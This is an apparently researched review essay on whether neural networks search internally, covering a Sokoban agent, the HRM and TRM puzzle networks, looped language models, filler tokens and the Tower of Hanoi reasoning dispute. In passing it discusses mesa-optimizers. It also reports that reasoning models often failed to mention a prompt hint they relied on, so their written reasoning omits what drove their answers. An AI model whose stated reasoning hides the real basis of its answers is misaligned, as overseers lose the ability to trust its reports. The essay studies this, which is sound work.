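Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real agent. They scaled up the weights that update and maintain its memory and changed nothing else. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas before it had failed from 16 by 16 upwards. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of the backtracking level, which it had managed only at 20 by 20. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the more detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2. According to the appendix, with 1.4 the plan on a 40 by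 40 level got stuck in a loop and the rest of the memory became chaotic. The simple calculation suggests a reason, since a factor of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 makes arrows grow stronger with distance, including those on wrong routes, which the negative numbers then cannot erase. On much larger levels, the rescaled agent's plans still faded.

The agent's method therefore extends to boards with 16 times the area of its training boards, but the agent fails on them with its original weights because of a fault in how strongly those weights carry the method out. Judged by behaviour alone, these failures looked like a sign that it had learned no general procedure. Success on a test of extrapolation depends on both the method and the precision of the weights, so failure is weak evidence about the method.

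### Whether the agent searches

The descriptions of this agent differ more than the findings do, mostly because the texts apply different criteria. When the FAR AI researchers released their copy of the agent in 2024, they presented it as the clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer that the field had lacked. A mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' term, is an optimizer that arises inside a network through training. The case then rested on behaviour, namely the gain from thinking steps and the pacing. The revised paper on the same agent leaned against search, although Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires it. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to "parallelized bidirectional search". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* answered "in the affirmative" the question whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a co-author of all three papers,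 so the differences hardly reflect a dispute between separate groups.

| Definition | What it requires | Whether the agent meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, in Bush and colleagues | Forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on them | Yes, if dropping a blocked route counts as evaluation |
| Search, in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper | Several plans, complete or partial, and a choice of the one with the highest value | Partial routes compete, but nobody has found a value for a whole plan |
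| Optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues | Search with an explicitly represented scoring rule | Only if the strength of an arrow counts as a score |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between plans. The first three have fairly clear counterparts in the agent. The arrows represent future pushes, the extension weights encode where a push takes a box, and the preference for going straight guides which route grows first. The case for search depends on the fourth. The paper proposes that the strength of the arrows is this value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the stronger route wins.

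But the paper points out that this strength ignores the length of the route, although every step loses reward. It treats the mismatch as a harmless case of a learned value that differs from the training reward. A simpler reading is that arrow strength records how well a chain of arrows has connected so far and doesn't estimate reward. A rule can pick the better-connected chain without predicting how good the result will be. The agent also has no objective that an engineer could read off and replace, as some alignment researchers hope to do with learned search. Its pull towards targets comes from filters that start routes there, and its preference for short routes comes from timing.

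The agent weakly meets the narrow definition of search when it chooses a route for a single box. It produces partial candidate routes, some in parallel, tests them against walls and other boxes, and keeps one. This is more than dead-end filling or the hand rule for running parity does, but much less than MuZero does, because the agent never works out and scores the position that a whole sequence of pushes would lead to.

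Comparing whole plans would matter most for choosing the order of the boxes, which remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first to save steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan it forms, without improving the solution. In one level from the 2024 paper, it endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target, a mistake that comparing complete plans would reveal but competition between arrows on single squares does not.

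## Small recursive networks on Sudoku and mazes

Hard Sudoku puzzles seem to require comparing whole solutions, which the Sokoban agent apparently does not do. Conventional programs solve them by backtracking, as standard SAT solvers do. Since 2025, several small recurrent networks have solved many such puzzles by repeatedly revising a complete draft of the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the first, HRM, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They thought its successive Sudoku drafts resembled depth-first search, which follows one guess as far as it goes before trying another.

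### Two loops and a stopping rule

HRM has 27 million weights, most of them in two modules of four transformer layers each. The low-level module keeps a working state. The high-level module keeps a second state, from which the network reads its answer. One pass through the network, called a segment, goes as follows:

1. The low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and both states.
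2. The high-level module updates its own state once, using both states.
3. The network repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. An output layer turns the high-level state into a complete answer, with every cell filled in.

This is the inner loop. In the outer loop, the next segment receives the puzzle again and continues from the previous segment's final states. With 16 segments, the effective depth is 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers.

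Deep supervision adjusts the network's weights after every segment by comparing the draft with the right answer. The next segment takes the resulting states as given, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. Each adjustment takes into account only the last update of each module within the segment. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the states have nearly stopped changing by then.

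To decide when to stop, the network estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing after each segment. In training, the reward for stopping is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The network stops when its estimate for stopping is higher than its estimate for continuing, or after 16 segments, though training sometimes imposes a random minimum to encourage longer runs. For the benchmark scores, it runs all 16 segments.

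*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a draft answer and a scratch state. In each round, it updates the scratch state six times with the puzzle as an input, then uses the scratch state to update the draft once. A segment has three rounds, which amount to 42 layers, or 672 over 16 segments. To decide when to stop, TRM estimates only the probability that the current draft is correct. The paper won first place in the 2025 paper awards from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC puzzle benchmarks.

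TRM is trained by backpropagating through the whole last round of recursion. When Jolicoeur-Martineau instead used HRM's shortcut, which backpropagates through only the final steps, accuracy on hard Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Replacing the loop with a fixed-point solver also made the network generalize worse, so TRM's success doesn't come from being an equilibrium model.

### New puzzles, but not harder ones

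Both papers use the same benchmarks. Sudoku-Extreme provides 1,000 training puzzles, and shuffling their digits, rows and columns produces more. TRM is tested on 423,000 other puzzles. A good conventional solver has to undo an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30 by 30 squares, all with a shortest path longer than 110. An ARC task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

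| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million for Sudoku, otherwise 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues also report "near-perfect" Sudoku accuracy, but that network had trained on the full collection of 3.8 million puzzles.

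None of these scores measures extrapolation. The Sudoku training and test puzzles come from the same collection, although the test puzzles are not disguised copies of the training puzzles. The training and test mazes come from the same generator, with the same length requirement. For ARC, the training data includes the example pairs from the test tasks. When HRM answers, it receives a task identifier instead of those examples, so it must have learned the task's rule in training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no tasks when given a blank or random identifier.

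*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) adds two tasks with controlled extrapolation tests. In one, networks must predict a cellular automaton up to ten steps further ahead than in training.

Viakhirev and colleagues ran the best test of extrapolation on Sudoku. They trained networks on puzzles with at most half the cells empty and tested them on emptier ones. On the least empty of the unseen levels, a TRM-style network solved 14% of puzzles with the number of iterations used in training and 21% with more. Their own network improved from 19% to 34%. Both networks therefore extrapolate and gain from extra computation, but only modestly.

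It is also debatable how much harder these puzzles are. *DART* (2026) counts a Sudoku with more blanks as harder because it takes more steps to solve. But only 6% of Viakhirev and colleagues' puzzles at that level have a single solution, and the networks got credit for any valid grid, so most of their successes did not require finding a unique solution. Training on shuffled copies, as HRM and TRM do, cut the extrapolation of Viakhirev and colleagues' design from 34% to 5%. A high score on Sudoku-Extreme may therefore be weak evidence of performance on emptier grids.

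Later networks score higher on the standard benchmarks. A 27-million-weight network in *Solve the Loop* (2026) reaches 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard.

### Which part produces the gain

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize first tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, and then varied the model's components one at a time on the public tasks.

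The two-module design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted without further tuning, scored within about five percentage points of it. The outer loop mattered much more. Networks trained with two segments scored 13 points higher than those trained with one, and with eight segments the score doubled.

But on ARC, most of that benefit came from the better weights the outer loop produced in training, and little came from extra computation at test time. The team found this by varying the number of segments at test time independently of the number used in training. A network trained with up to 16 segments and allowed only one at test time still beat a network trained with one by more than 15 points. Further segments at test time added less. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reported a similar pattern for TRM, which reached most of its final accuracy in the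 first cycle.

When ARC Prize trained HRM on just the 400 tasks used for evaluation, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its performance comes from learning those particular tasks from their examples.

Solving Sudoku takes repetition but, again, not the hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks. The one-pass networks still got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle, while a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM. The order of the layers also seems to matter little. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) applies TRM's two layers in random order and reaches 89.2%, compared with 87.6% for the fixed order. This is evidence against the network running a program of distinct stages in a required order.

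### Long runs on hard Sudoku

Extra segments at test time help much more on Sudoku than on ARC. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 test puzzles from a list of exceptionally hard ones. With the weights unchanged, running the networks for 512 segments instead of 16 raised the share of puzzles solved from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it. These figures count a puzzle as solved once the right grid has appeared, even if the network later changes it. The version with attention briefly lost 16 of its 875 solutions but had recovered them all by the end, so counting only its final grids would also give 87.5%.

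The network's state keeps changing a great deal until the puzzle is solved. In the segment where the network solves it, the high-level state nearly always makes its largest jump so far, and then the changes subside. In puzzles that stay unsolved, the state is still changing at segment 512.

The solving times somewhat resemble those of a process that depends on chance. Of the puzzles that the attention version solved after segment 16, it had solved a quarter by segment 33, half by segment 62 and three quarters by segment 130. A process with a constant chance of about 1.5% per segment would reach those fractions by segments 35, 62 and 108. But such a process would solve almost all the puzzles by segment 512, whereas the network left 125 of the 408 unsolved. The network also makes no random choices as it runs. It could still produce such times if its state changes irregularly until it happens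 to reach a stable answer, and if reaching one is much less likely on some puzzles than on others.

The puzzles' difficulty ratings also give little support to the comparison with depth-first search. The dataset rates each puzzle by how many guesses a conventional solver must undo, so a network that backtracked similarly should tend to fail on the highest-rated puzzles. The puzzles still unsolved at the end had, if anything, slightly lower ratings than the rest. As with A* and the Sokoban agent, this is evidence against only one kind of search, and every puzzle on the list is hard.

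We learn less about long runs from mazes, because both networks usually finish them within the first few segments. Krishna and colleagues also found that many of the answers marked wrong were valid paths that differed from the answer key.

### Reasoning or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's state through individual puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as it would if each segment improved the draft a little. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops quickly at first and then stays flat for many segments, after which it either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

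Some of the flat stretches occur near false stable states, which attract the network even though their answers are wrong. The network may stay in one permanently, or stay for a while and then jump to the right answer. In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped the area around a false state and a true one. The network reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the true state, but was long delayed or failed when it started closer to the false one.

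To see what might keep the network there, they counted conflicts, adding one for each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box, so a correct grid scores zero. Swapping two digits that share both a row and a box in a solved grid leaves that row and box correct but creates a duplicate in each of the two columns, for a score of 2. Putting one of the digits back removes one duplicate but creates two more, in the row and the box, so the score rises to 3. The score returns to zero only when both digits are restored, so a procedure that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements would be stuck.

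HRM can change many cells at once, but Ren and Liu found a similar barrier between the two states they mapped. The conflict count rose slightly on the way from the false state to the true one before falling to zero. They caution that it is premature to conclude that HRM minimizes such a count.

Surprisingly, HRM sometimes failed on very easy puzzles, even those with only one empty cell. On other nearly complete puzzles, it found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one, and it stayed stable on only about 75% of them. Nothing in the architecture forces it to keep the given digits. Ren and Liu explain that it was trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little practice in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from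 55.0% to 59.9%.

A backtracking program would immediately fill in a single empty cell, so the network's failure to do so is evidence against Wang and colleagues' reading. The evidence is not decisive, because a network can have a workable method and still carry it out badly on unfamiliar inputs, as the Sokoban agent's fading arrows showed.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, because most segments make no progress and the network doesn't direct its exploration. Rodrigues and Kang instead describe "constraint-aware iterative refinement". In their tests, copying a high-level state from a later segment into an earlier one slightly improved the answer, and copying a state from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's digits. The network evidently carries forward a single draft specific to the puzzle. But the evidence that this draft improves steadily consists of averages over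 many puzzles, and Ren and Liu showed that such averages can hide sudden jumps on individual puzzles.

A sudden finish could also come from careful deduction rather than a lucky guess, because progress on many Sudokus seems to stall until one crucial digit unlocks all the others. The false stable states are better evidence for Ren and Liu's view, since sound deduction would never settle on a grid that breaks the rules.

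### Several attempts and a choice between them

If HRM gets trapped near the first stable state it reaches, varied attempts should help. Ren and Liu gave it nine extra versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, for instance with every 3 and 7 swapped. Each version is logically the same puzzle but a new input to HRM. They also ran ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. They discarded attempts that failed to halt within the limit and took a majority vote among the rest.

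| Method | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.0% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Both, with easier puzzles added to training | 96.9% |

On Maze-Hard, the saved copies raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while exchanging the start and the exit raised it only to 76.7%.

These attempts are far from independent. If ten attempts each had an independent 55% chance of being right, at least one would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Relabelling achieved 73.2%, partly because a vote can reject a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached, but probably also because a network that fails on a puzzle once tends to fail on it again.

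The whole procedure is a search in the narrow sense, because it produces several candidate solutions, evaluates them by whether they halted and how many attempts agree, and chooses one. But the network supplies only the candidates and the halting signal, and the researchers' code chooses among them. Someone who saw only a graph of accuracy against computation could easily credit the network with the search. The published ARC scores also come partly from a similar procedure, since both HRM and TRM answer up to 1,000 altered versions of each task and submit the most common answers.

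The halting signal depends on the network's estimate of whether its draft is right. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM uses this estimate to determine when to stop with relatively good accuracy. These networks have therefore learned to evaluate a finished draft, which is one component of search, but the comparison between attempts still happens outside them.

Krishna and colleagues added a backtracking search program. It kept the network's four highest-rated digits for each blank cell and searched for a valid grid using only those digits. This solved 22.3 percentage points more puzzles, but keeping three or fewer digits made almost no difference. With all nine digits allowed, the program would solve every puzzle without the network, so the gain comes at least as much from the backtracking as from the ratings.

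A long run of a single TRM might do something similar internally. It passes through many drafts, leaves the wrong ones and almost always keeps the right one, as if it were testing each in turn. This would count as search only if the network evaluated its drafts and used the result. Rodrigues and Kang looked for signs of evaluation in HRM, and their probes predicted from its state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke a rule. But removing the directions the probes used changed performance no more than removing random ones. HRM may also store the same information in other directions, so the test doesn't rule out evaluation, but nobody has yet shown that HRM uses a record of conflicts to decide which drafts to abandon.

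## Language models given more computation

HRM and TRM train on one kind of puzzle at a time, whereas a language model learns to predict text. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can give it more computation by repeating some of its layers, inserting tokens that carry no content, or letting it write out its reasoning before it answers.

Each method can raise accuracy without changing the weights, but they extend the computation in different ways. A transformer with L layers processes all positions in a text at once. Each layer computes its output at a position from the previous layer's outputs at that position and earlier ones. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore pass through at most L layers before the model produces the next token. Repeating layers lengthens this chain, and so does generating text, because each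 new token starts at the first layer and passes through all L layers again. Tokens without content only add parallel computation and don't lengthen the chain.

### Repeated layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built Huginn, the language model whose internal states sometimes move in circles, to test repeated layers on ordinary text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes a design similar to Bansal and colleagues' networks with re-feeding. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs r times, and two final layers predict the next token. The effective depth is therefore 4 + 4r, or 132 layers for r = 32. The block starts from a random state, and training varied r randomly around an average of 32.

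| Test | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (SciQ) | 47% | 85% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 49% | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 24% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |

Guessing would score 50% on the pronoun questions and 25% on the science and exam questions. Huginn needs only about eight iterations for the science questions, while its accuracy on the exam questions barely rises above chance until 16. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved none with one iteration and 42% with 32, though there it also wrote out its working.

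These gains are smaller than they look. Training used about 32 iterations on average, so running the network with only one or four stops it far short of its usual depth. An ordinary model cut off after its first few layers would also do badly. A better comparison is with a twin model that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2% of the school maths problems and the recurrent model solved 10%. On science facts, they scored 73% and 81%. Depth evidently helps more with maths than with recall. But the recurrent model also used far more computation during training, and the comparison doesn't show what the extra layers do.

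The number of useful iterations increases with the amount of text in the prompt. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 or more examples.

The number of iterations Huginn needs does not clearly depend on how much there is to derive. In one test, Huginn stopped iterating as soon as its prediction for the next token had almost stopped changing. If each iteration carried out one step of a derivation, maths questions should have needed the most iterations. But questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more iterations on average than high school mathematics. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since most tokens in a maths answer are easy to predict.

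Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of the models they studied, each layer of the repeated block settles into its own fixed point, so the state follows the same cycle at every iteration. Each iteration also tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through from its first layer to its last. An iteration therefore looks more like rereading the whole text than like writing the next line of a proof. Iterations could still carry out successive steps, because a second reading can build on the results of the first, and the small looped transformers that Zhou and colleagues studied did carry a state forward step by step. Once the cycle has settled, though, further iterations can add little.

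No one has shown that the hidden iterations compare candidates. Geiping and colleagues hope that repeated layers will let a model explore several directions at once, but their evidence is the paths that the model's internal states follow, which don't reveal any candidates. Their example of what the design can learn is gradient descent, an iterative algorithm.

Longer runs on harder problems have another possible cause. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Gilpin, 2026) attributes them to saddle points, which are states that draw the computation in from some directions and release it in others. Reasoning models linger near these states, which correspond to almost correct solutions. A model could therefore take longer on a hard Sudoku because it is stuck, much as HRM was near its false stable states, rather than because it has more options to go through.

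The architecture alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the network learned to ignore its state and predicted text no better with 32 iterations than with one. Developers can also add the loop after training a model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts a model with a billion weights by repeating its middle layers and continuing its training with a random number of passes. The strongest models may also use this technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth".

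### Tokens without content

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether extra tokens help even when they say nothing. They trained small transformers, with four layers and 34 million weights, on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zeros when each column keeps only its last digit. Take four strings:

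A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13.

The answer is yes because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do the second digits. One way to find this is to add up each of the six pairs and look for a third string that completes it. C and D give 35, and B completes them because it is 75.

A row of dots between the question and the answer gives a transformer extra positions at which to carry out this method. At each dot, the network can add one pair of strings in one layer and look for the missing string in the next, and it can do this at all the dots at once. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the networks scored 100% with the dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing. On lists of six, they did not need the dots.

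The networks benefited from dots only when their training also included worked examples that listed the pair sums independently of one another. On lists of 14 strings, networks that saw only dots in training stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people reason. Networks trained on these examples gained nothing from dots in eight of nine runs.

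The reason is the length of the chain of computations that depend on one another. Giving a 60-layer model 300 dots adds 300 × 60 = 18,000 layer computations, but none of them can depend on more than 60 layers of earlier work. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning instead, each token can record a result for the next to use, and the chain can reach 301 × 60 = 18,060 layers. As Pfau and colleagues point out, a reasonable number of dots doesn't lift the limit that complexity theory places on networks of fixed depth. That limit probably prevents them from solving the general maze problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph.

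The 3SUM method tests a candidate pair at every dot, but it fixes all the candidates in advance and tests them in parallel. A solver that backtracks must find that one attempt has failed before it can choose the next, and dots add no steps for that. A gain from dots may therefore come from a brute-force check of many options or from more room for ordinary calculation, but it does not indicate a step-by-step search.

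Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but later ones do, without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer maths problems immediately, with or without a string of numbers after the question, such as "1 2 3" and so on up to 300. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ran similar tests on models with public weights. The competition maths and arithmetic results below are from Greenblatt, and the rest are from Brauer et al.

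| Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition maths | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy competition maths | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | Easy competition maths | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
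| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers, but they do not always do so. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell sharply with filler but rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. The gain does not come from the wording of the prompt. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, the model scored 45.8%, about the same as its baseline score without filler. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

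Brauer and colleagues then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states at the dots. When asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3 typically represents the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appears in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model gets such a question wrong, the two numbers are still present but the sum is missing. Copying the internal states at 100 dots from one question into another moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the model uses what it computes at the dots.

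When the model solved systems of equations with filler dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without dots, but across more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Computation with filler thus resembles an ordinary single pass with more positions to work in, even on a problem whose steps depend on one another. The chain of steps is short enough to fit into the model's layers, and the model carries it out more reliably when it can spread the work across several positions.

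This makes rising accuracy weaker evidence that a process is running for longer. Opus 4.5's arithmetic score rose from 46.8% without filler to 58.7% with the numbers up to 100 as filler, then fell to 55.5% with the numbers up to 1,000. Accuracy also rises and then falls in a recurrent network that overthinks, but here the longest chain of dependent layers stayed the same length. The gain from filler is also small compared with the gain from written reasoning. On the competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, while up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning raised it to 91%.

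### Written reasoning and the puzzle dispute

A model that writes out its reasoning can write an attempt, find a mistake and try something else. That would be search in the narrow sense, and people could read it. But writing more can also help when the task is only to recall a stored fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer thinking recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models had failed to recall directly.

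*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to test written reasoning on problems of increasing size. It tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were limited to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
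- **Checker Jumping.** Swap red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forward.
- **River Crossing.** Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
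| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Depends on the pattern | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as models with it, or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on large ones. The amount of reasoning rose with puzzle size, then fell near the size at which the models began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical article in Communications of the ACM, took the results as proof that reasoning models still can't reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

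In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the first version of the study counted failures on such puzzles against the models. Listing the moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens per move, so a model reaches the 64,000-token limit at 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they did so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

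The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But neither point explains the collapse, since three pairs can cross in 11 moves and the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which one would not expect if the model had merely cut the list of moves short.

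The more important question is whether Tower of Hanoi tests search at all.

### A long answer without a search

To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. The number of moves T(n) is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, this gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

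It does not make any single move harder to find. Call the pegs A, B and C, with the stack on A and the goal on C. A player can alternate between two moves:

1. Move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. The cycle is A, C, B if the number of disks is odd and A, B, C if it is even.
2. Make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the rule gives this solution:

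| Move | Step | Disk | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest disk | 1 | A | C |
| 2 | Only other move | 2 | A | B |
| 3 | Smallest disk | 1 | C | B |
| 4 | Only other move | 3 | A | C |
| 5 | Smallest disk | 1 | B | A |
| 6 | Only other move | 2 | B | C |
| 7 | Smallest disk | 1 | A | C |

With 20 disks, the same rule produces 1,048,575 moves without trying alternatives or backtracking. It is an iterative algorithm, like the hand rule for running parity. Solving 20 disks would therefore show that a model is very accurate, but not that it searches.

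Failure is no more informative, because occasional wrong moves are enough to cause a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, it completes 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and 0.003% with 10. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse remained when DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable token. That rules out random sampling as the cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong. They have better evidence from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate doesn't explain that difference, so individual moves must also become less reliable in larger puzzles.

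The most surprising result from Shojaee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The models did no better on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt contained the algorithm. They see this as a deeper limitation, since following a method should be easier than finding one. For the question of search, the result mainly shows that finding the method wasn't the obstacle. *LEAD* (2026) accordingly uses the same two puzzles to test execution. It gives the best strategy in the prompt and distinguishes between choosing a wrong move and losing track of the position.

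River Crossing is a better test of search. With three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on either bank, which makes 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them forbidden. A person could go through them all on a sheet of paper by keeping a list of those already tried. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not search carefully here. It produced only about four valid moves, although it nearly always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

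Blocks World could also test search, but the instructions made the result harder to interpret. Lawsen notes that the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one.

### How written reasoning explores alternatives

Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while thinking and checked each one. On easy puzzles, the model often wrote a correct solution early, then continued with incorrect ones. On medium puzzles, the incorrect solutions mostly came first. On hard puzzles, the model wrote no correct solutions and often stuck to an early wrong answer until it ran out of tokens.

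The model's output shows several candidate solutions. On medium puzzles, the model discards wrong ones and ends with a right one, which fits the narrow definition of search. But its search is unsystematic, unlike that of a backtracking program, which records what it has ruled out and so would not keep a failed attempt or replace a correct solution with a wrong one. The prompt may also have made the search look more explicit, because it told the models to write out the full list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution.

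The text a model writes while reasoning is also an incomplete record of its computation. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier tests in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the prompt, but the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. A model might weigh alternatives without writing them down, or write down alternatives that don't affect its answer.

The models in the puzzle dispute are several generations old, so their collapse points don't establish the limits of current models. Newer models were still weak at exploration in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Both models scored below 1%.

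By July, two newer models had each solved 13 of 14 levels of Baba Is You, a puzzle game with known rules that the player changes by pushing words around (Quesma, *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Each model had one run, working as a coding agent. Such an agent can write and run programs, so a solved level does not show whether any search took place in the model's reasoning or in a program it wrote.

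### Extrapolation when the training data are unknown

To measure extrapolation, a researcher has to know how large the training problems were, as in Bansal and colleagues' work, where the training mazes were 9 by 9. Nobody outside the company that develops a commercial language model knows what its training text contained, and that text may well include solutions to Tower of Hanoi puzzles of many sizes.

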